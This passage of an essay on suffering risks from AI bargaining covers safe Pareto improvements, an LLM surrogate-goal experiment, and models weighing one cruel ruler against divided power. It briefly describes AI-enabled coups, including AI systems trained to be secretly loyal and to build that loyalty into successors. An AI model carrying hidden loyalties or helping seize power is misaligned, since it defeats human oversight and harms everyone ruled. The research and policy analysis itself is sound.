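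If two assistants scheduling a meeting each insist on their own employer's favourite slot, no meeting takes place. Bargaining programs can clash in the same way. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program keep its original demand but add a list of outcomes it would accept if the demands clashed. The list can depend on the other program's code. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, and if they don't, the clash remains unresolved.

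An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A player's part of the "Pareto meet minimum" is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example this is 1 for each employer, which is what slot 3 gives them. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well if its program allows a fallback at least this far. If both programs do so, neither employer gets less than 1. The fallback gives an opponent no more than its own worst efficient outcome would, so offering it shouldn't encourage the opponent to hold out.

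In the button example, the two efficient outcomes are that Bob pays $1,000 or that Alice leaves him alone. The guarantee would therefore leave Alice with at least $10,000 and Bob with at least $9,000, which rules out pressing the button. Bob could destroy $1,000 of his own money instead. But if Bob could give Alice everything he owned, that outcome would also be efficient, and he would be guaranteed nothing.

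The proof assumes that the programs read each other perfectly, know all the payoffs, and commit at the same time. The players must also be sure that nobody will punish them for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* adds that the main algorithm needs changing, because it offers the fallback even to a program that has become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems like a simple fix, but the agenda says this still needs checking. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need simultaneous commitments, which would matter a great deal for the race to commit first.

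### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

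The researchers compared four methods:

- They explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on examples, to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
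- They used the same three steps, but fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

The three-step method separates the steps because a model told that the threat is harmless may be less likely to give in, like the caravan's owner. The model that makes the decision therefore receives only the ordinary threat.

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in. They squared the difference between its rate of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original rate for the ordinary threat, then averaged this over the scenarios. Zero is a perfect score, and 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The simple prompt also changed how the model responded to ordinary threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

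To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change the model's behavior in these scenarios.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with the model reasoning first | A little over 5 points |
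| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but did not hurt GPT-4. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness. Its effect on how often models gave in to pointless threats varied by model.

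The researchers did all the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models had long overtaken it by the time the paper appeared. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. It learned better from its own earlier answers than from GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 was less suited to the three-step method because it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results.

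The experiment shows that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, which is necessary for a surrogate goal to work. It does not show that threateners would switch to the harmless kind, because no threatener in the experiment could choose which kind to make. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also hire guards, call for help or make a counter-offer. The paper suggests that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

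### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could make this impossible. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to limit a later conflict. The developers could make an exception that lets the AI adopt one if no humans are left to ask.

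The agenda also considers what an AI would have to show before rivals joined in. It might have to show that it makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter condition is that its demands are also the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An AI that demands 60% of a resource from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safe improvement. This is a more precise form of Kovařík's objection. The agenda leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary.

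In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make these methods more likely. Participants asked for clearer concepts and for tests for unambiguously bad behaviour. The center has since started testing whether models make commitments that rule out safe improvements, and is building a benchmark of how well they reason about the subject. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests and the next steps. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts, even when given plenty of background material. The center says a shortage of people is holding back the work, and it ran a four-week online course in August to train more.

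### Who each defence protects

A defence can save the target's resources without helping the victims, or help the victims without saving the resources.

| Defence | Target's resources | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming indifferent to the victims | Safe from this kind of threat | Lose a protector, and may suffer if the threatener doesn't notice the change |
| Refusing every demand | Safe if threateners believe it | Safe if threateners believe it, but in more danger if too few do |
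| Punishing threateners | Safer if the punishment deters them | Safer if the punishment deters them |
| Surrogate goal | Still exposed | Safe if the threatener switches |
| Other safe Pareto improvements | About as exposed as before | Safer only if the agreement covers them |

A "safe Pareto improvement" is safe only for the parties that are bargaining. If South minds the victims' suffering more than losing the territory, that suffering must be limited to leave South no worse off than if it had given up the territory. The less South minds the suffering, the higher that limit is. An agreement to settle disputes with simulated wars could even create new victims if the simulated soldiers could suffer.

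Redirection also fails against a threatener that wants the victims to suffer, because burning money would not satisfy it. Punishment might still deter such a threatener, but keeping the victims out of its reach would be more reliable.

Surrogate goals look like the best protection for victims against a threatener that only wants leverage, because they work even when bargaining fails. Their main drawback is that threateners can still gain from extortion, which would leave altruistic powers with fewer resources for preventing other kinds of suffering.

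## Whether threats cancel the suffering that divided power prevents

None of these defences is certain to work, so rival powers would probably carry out some of their threats. But if the world had one ruler, that ruler might be cruel and nobody could intervene. Whether threats make divided power worse than a single ruler depends on how much of that cruelty divided power would prevent.

### One cruel ruler with everything

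Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, imagine someone like Hitler or Stalin using advanced AI to take control of the Earth, and eventually of much more. Such a ruler might become immortal by uploading their mind to a computer. They count this as a suffering risk because nobody would be left to restrain the ruler's sadism. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly.

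Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they score very high on traits such as sadism, psychopathy and narcissism. Malevolent people may be more common among leaders than in the general population, because they badly want power and some of these traits help them get it. The evidence is fairly weak, because researchers can't give personality tests to dead dictators, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev, ruled comparatively well, so a single ruler would not necessarily be cruel.

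A ruler can also cause suffering on purpose without enjoying it. Fanatics may believe that their enemies deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements and regimes, and less than 3% to democracies, though democracies were rare for much of that time. It also reports a survey in six countries. Among the 1,084 of 3,082 respondents who met the survey's criteria, 11% to 25%, depending on the country, agreed that people should create a hell if none exists, said that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Endorsing hell in an online survey has no consequences for the respondent, and presumably few of these people would build one.

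A ruler with obedient AI systems would not need human guards or officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one person might gain control of such systems. A head of state could demand military robots that obeyed nobody else. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal, and those systems could build the same loyalty into the next generation they helped design. If such a coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, its leader might go on to control the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely.

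*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* adds that the group needed for some kinds of coup is shrinking. As the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model spread to other companies and to open models, a few people could disrupt a state's critical systems at the right moment and would not need overwhelming force.

Rival powers limit the damage a cruel ruler can do, most simply by owning things that the ruler would otherwise control. They can also invade, or give people somewhere to flee. They may sometimes be able to buy better treatment for the victims. In Forethought's essay on moral trade, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who did care could pay the others to treat those minds well, as long as this was cheap. If one ruler owned everything, the minority would have nothing to pay with.

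### A break-even point for threats

Suppose, for illustration, that each ruler has a 1% chance of being cruel, and that a cruel ruler spends 10% of its resources on making others suffer. A single ruler of everything would then spend, on average, 0.1% of all resources on causing suffering.

Ten equal powers with independent rulers give the same average as a single ruler, because each is just as likely to be cruel but owns a tenth as much. But they make an extreme outcome much less likely. For ten powers to spend 5% of all resources on suffering, at least five of them would have to be cruel at once. The chance of that is about 2 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 100 for a single ruler. The chance for ten powers would be much higher if they shared an ideology or relied on the same AI model.

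Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use similar reasoning about human survival. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one, there is a 90% risk that it won't share them. With ten, the chance that at least one will is 65%, and with very many, about a tenth will. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many powers for this reason, but say that persistent conflict could reverse the conclusion.

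To lower the average, the powers have to restrain each other. Suppose they prevent 80% of the cruelty. The average share of resources spent on suffering then falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, a gain of 0.08%. More generally, the gain is

chance that a ruler is cruel × share it would spend on suffering × fraction that rivals prevent

If resources spent on executed threats cause as much suffering as the same amount spent on cruelty, executed threats cancel this gain once they use 0.08% of all resources. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, they use 1%, more than twelve times as much.

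The break-even point is different in the extreme case, where a single ruler has a 1% chance of spending at least 5% of all resources on creating suffering. Divided power loses its advantage in this case if threats that are carried out also have about a 1% chance of using that much.

### Average suffering and the worst case

Threats could cancel one of these gains without cancelling the other.

| World | Average share spent on suffering | Chance that the share is 5% or more |
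|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 0.10% | 1% |
| Ten powers, with many small executed threats that always add up to 0.2% | 0.22% | Almost zero |
| Ten powers, with a 1.2% chance of a threat catastrophe that uses 5% | 0.08% | 1.2% |

With many small threats, the ten powers cause more than twice as much suffering on average as the single ruler, but they almost never cause an extreme amount. With one rare catastrophe, the ten powers cause less suffering on average than the single ruler but are slightly more likely to reach 5%. People who agree on the numbers in the table could therefore still disagree about which world is safer.

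If suffering simply adds up, the average is the right measure. It already gives a huge disaster more weight than a small one, so adding extra weight would count the disaster's size twice. One reason to pay special attention to the extreme case is that it may be harder to recover from. After a few terrible threats have been carried out, rival powers could still learn from them and agree on a ban, while a world with one cruel and permanent ruler may never get another chance. This difference affects how long the suffering lasts, so an average that covered the whole future would include it.

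The worst case also depends on what share counts as extreme. If the threshold is 10%, the single ruler still has a 1% chance of reaching it, but the threat catastrophe in the table does not reach it.

A very low line has the opposite effect. The chance that at least one of ten rulers is cruel is 9.6%, and that ruler could spend 1% of all resources on suffering. In a civilisation spread over many stars, this could easily exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Dividing power would then make an s-risk more likely in Sotala and Gloor's sense, even if nobody made threats. If rivals completely stopped four out of five cruel rulers, the chance that at least one remained would be 2%, still twice the figure for a single ruler. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises a similar concern about fanatics who permanently hold just 1% of the accessible universe. This concern matters most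 on moral views in which a small amount of suffering can spoil an otherwise good future.

### How the number of powers changes the result

With more powers, there are more pairs that can clash. In the button example, carrying out the threat cost Alice 5% of her wealth. Suppose executed threats between powers also permanently use up 5% of the threatener's resources, and that rivals still prevent 80% of the cruelty. We can then calculate how high the probability of an executed threat would have to be for each pair to cancel the gain in the average.

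| Number of equal powers | Pairs | Chance that cruel rulers spend 5% or more of all resources, without restraint | Chance of an executed threat per pair that cancels the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 in 100 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 45 | 2 in 100 million | 0.36% |
| 20 | 190 | Practically zero | 0.17% |

If two powers do not restrain each other, the chance that 5% of all resources go to cruelty is twice as high as with one ruler, because either ruler, if cruel, could spend that much from half the world's resources. With five or more powers this danger nearly disappears, but the powers can then tolerate fewer executed threats.

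The record of coercion suggests that anywhere from 3% to about half of threats might be carried out. If 30% are carried out, ten powers reach the break-even point once about one pair in 85 makes a threat of this size. If only 3% are, about one pair in eight would have to make one. Nobody knows how often rivals would make such threats, but one pair in 85 does not seem like many.

A threat catastrophe that used 5% of all resources would be harder to produce. With ten equal powers, one would have to spend half its resources, or all ten would have to carry out threats that each used 5% of their own. The second could happen if alliances linked their disputes, so that one failed bargain set off others. With only two equal powers, one could reach the same total alone by spending a tenth of its resources.

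The table assumes that every pair of powers is equally likely to clash, but governments may not have time to threaten every rival. If each power seriously threatened only one rival at a time, the share of resources lost to threats would not grow with the number of powers. The model also stops making sense when there are very many powers. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a world of almost infinitely many, and suggests using game theory for the first and the tools of economics and evolution for the second. In a world of countless small powers, no single one could threaten very much, and the larger danger might be competition that left none of them with resources to spare for kindness.

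The powers' values matter too, because the riskiest pairs are those in which only one side cares about the victims. Among ten powers, there are nine such pairs if one power cares, 25 if five do, and nine if nine do. But the powers that care are also the most likely to restrain a cruel ruler. Suppose each of them prevents 8% of the cruelty, so that ten would prevent 80%.

| Powers that care | Pairs in which one cares and the other does not | Cruelty prevented | Chance of an executed threat per pair that cancels the average gain |
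|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8% | 0.18% |
| 5 | 25 | 40% | 0.32% |
| 9 | 9 | 72% | 1.6% |

A world with nine caring powers can tolerate far more harm from threats than a world with one, although both have nine risky pairs. On these assumptions, persuading more powers to care helps, even though each new one is a new target, because the cruelty prevented grows faster than the number of risky pairs, which starts to fall once more than half of the powers care. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, by contrast, only a small minority of the superintelligences are friendly, and they would be obvious targets for extortion.

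Defences against threats strengthen the case for divided power. If surrogate goals diverted 92% of executed threats to something harmless, ten powers could tolerate a 4.4% chance of an executed threat per pair, up from 0.36%. Fake victims would have a similar effect, because a cruel ruler, unlike a threatener, has a reason to make sure the suffering is real. Doubts about whether simulated minds can suffer matter less, because they reduce both sides of the comparison equally if both the threatener and the cruel ruler would use such minds.

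### Whether rivals would stop a cruel ruler

This model's result depends heavily on the 80% figure. If rivals prevented no cruelty, dividing power would not lower the average, and a single executed threat would raise it.

History suggests that 80% may be too optimistic. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian fanatical regimes. Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but only after millions had died. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet it can threaten enough damage to keep stronger countries from intervening in its prison camps.

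Intervention could become rarer still. Defence may be easier than attack in space, and people may not want to fight a distant power over minds they are not sure can suffer. Many societies also have a strong norm against interfering in other countries, usually for good reasons.

Rivalry might make cruel rulers more common. By a rough count in the same work, more than 70% of major revolutions from 1900 to 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. Rivals also arm fanatics against each other, as the United States did when it backed Islamist fighters against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. If rivalry raised the chance that a ruler was cruel from 1% to 2%, and rivals prevented only half of the cruelty, the average would return to 0.1%. The ten powers would then have gained nothing by dividing power, even before counting any threats.

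Rivals might also reduce suffering without fighting, because a cruel ruler who has to prepare for war has less to spend on cruelty. North Korea, for example, probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its military and nuclear programme. However, an arms race is an expensive way to limit cruelty.

Restraint and threats are also connected, which the model ignores. Apart from invading, one of the main ways to stop a cruel ruler is to threaten retaliation, and the ruler may respond by threatening the people it already holds. This could happen between North and South if South tried to rescue its co-religionists. As rivals prevent a larger fraction of cruelty, the number of threats carried out may therefore rise too, and it is hard to say which would rise faster.

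### Why failed bargains might do more harm

The best argument for fearing threats more than cruelty is that a ruler needs only an ordinary motive to make a threat. In the model, 99% of rulers have no interest in cruelty. But nearly all of them want territory, money or security, and some may be willing to threaten suffering to get it. Even a leader who hated suffering might make such a threat, believing the target would surrender.

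The difference could grow over time. Suppose each pair among ten powers had a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a failed threat that permanently tied up 5% of the threatener's resources. The total would pass the break-even point after about 3,600 years, which is short for a civilisation spreading through the galaxy. Reaching that point would take much longer if powers ended most punishments after a while or learned from the early disasters, but a power that had built its threats into machines might struggle to do either.

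Someone who takes this view can also hope that a single ruler would turn out well. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was valuable and pursuing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are sceptical, because people who start with different values and reflect in different ways may end up far apart, even with superintelligent advisers, and a fanatic might not want to reflect at all. Even if the eventual ruler turned out well, rivals might make some of their most desperate threats during the struggle to become that ruler.

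This position is most convincing if causing suffering takes few resources, commitments are permanent, and most powers are indifferent to the victims. It could be true even if none of the powers were evil.

### Why one ruler might still be worse

Those who fear concentrated power can reply that the model underestimates the risk from a single ruler. It gives every ruler the same 1% chance of being cruel, but somebody who seized the whole world would not be a typical leader. Fanatics have often come to power through coups and revolutions, and they may be better at these than people with more scruples. Suppose a usurper had a 10% chance of being cruel, while the leaders of ten separate powers still had a 1% chance each. On average, the single ruler would then spend 1% of all resources on suffering, and the ten leaders together would spend 0.02%. Threats would have to use 0.98% of all resources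 to cancel the difference, about twelve times as much as before.

Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why similar people would not take over the ten powers. Forethought's report on coups gives a partial answer. It says the risk of an AI-enabled coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, because a project far ahead of the rest could hide its plans and overpower everyone else. Several strong projects could check each other, although a company executive or an official might still use one to seize a state.

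A single ruling office also carries a risk each time it changes hands. If each new holder has a 1% chance of being cruel, and a cruel holder can make its rule permanent, there is a 63% chance that this will happen within 100 holders. If ten equal powers divided the world, each would face the same risk, but one bad succession would permanently affect only a tenth of the world unless that power conquered the others.

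A single ruler could also do lasting damage without being cruel. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that centralised control could permanently fix values that ignore what much of humanity wants. If the ruler didn't care about digital minds, for example, it might exploit enormous numbers of them, and no independent power could offer them refuge. The model leaves out this suffering because nobody intends it, but the suffering would be a reason to divide power if other powers treated such minds better.

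Malevolent rulers would also make a divided world more dangerous. Althaus and Baumann think such rulers are probably more willing than other people to make threats and less interested in bargaining peacefully. This weakens the case for dividing power, but it also means keeping malevolent people out of office should help however many powers there are.

### Better institutions or more powers

The last point leads to a third position, that the quality of institutions matters more than the number of powers. Ten dictators might be worse than one world government with elections, courts and limits on what any official can do. Suppose those limits cut the chance of a cruel ruler to 0.1%, and a cruel ruler could spend only 1% of all resources on suffering before others stepped in. The average share of resources spent on suffering would then be 0.001%, a hundredth of the figure for one unrestrained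 ruler. Adding nine rivals that prevented 80% of the cruelty reduced the unrestrained ruler's figure only to a fifth. The ranking could reverse, but only if institutions were much weaker or powers restrained each other much more.

People may not be able to choose how many powers there are. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, that gives a 74% chance that several powers will have transformative AI. People may have more influence over the rules that govern those powers.

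Fanatical powers would create a dilemma for those rules. Complete sovereignty would let fanatics do as they like to anyone inside their borders, while making every decision jointly would give them a say over everyone else. One possible answer is to leave most decisions to each power but enforce a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. This would forbid torture whether a ruler did it out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. It would not stop threats to destroy property or withhold trade, but those would be less likely to end in suffering.

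Somebody would still have to enforce the law, and whoever commanded the enforcers might use them to take over. To reduce this danger, Forethought's report on coups suggests that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and train systems to refuse illegal orders. A powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards, so the institutions would need them in place before anyone had the means to seize power.

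This would divide power inside an institution instead of between sovereign rivals. A supplier or military commander could still try to bargain with threats, but would face a court and other forces that did not depend on them. It is uncertain whether the court could stay independent once AI systems did most of the enforcing, because a leader who controlled those systems could ignore its rulings.
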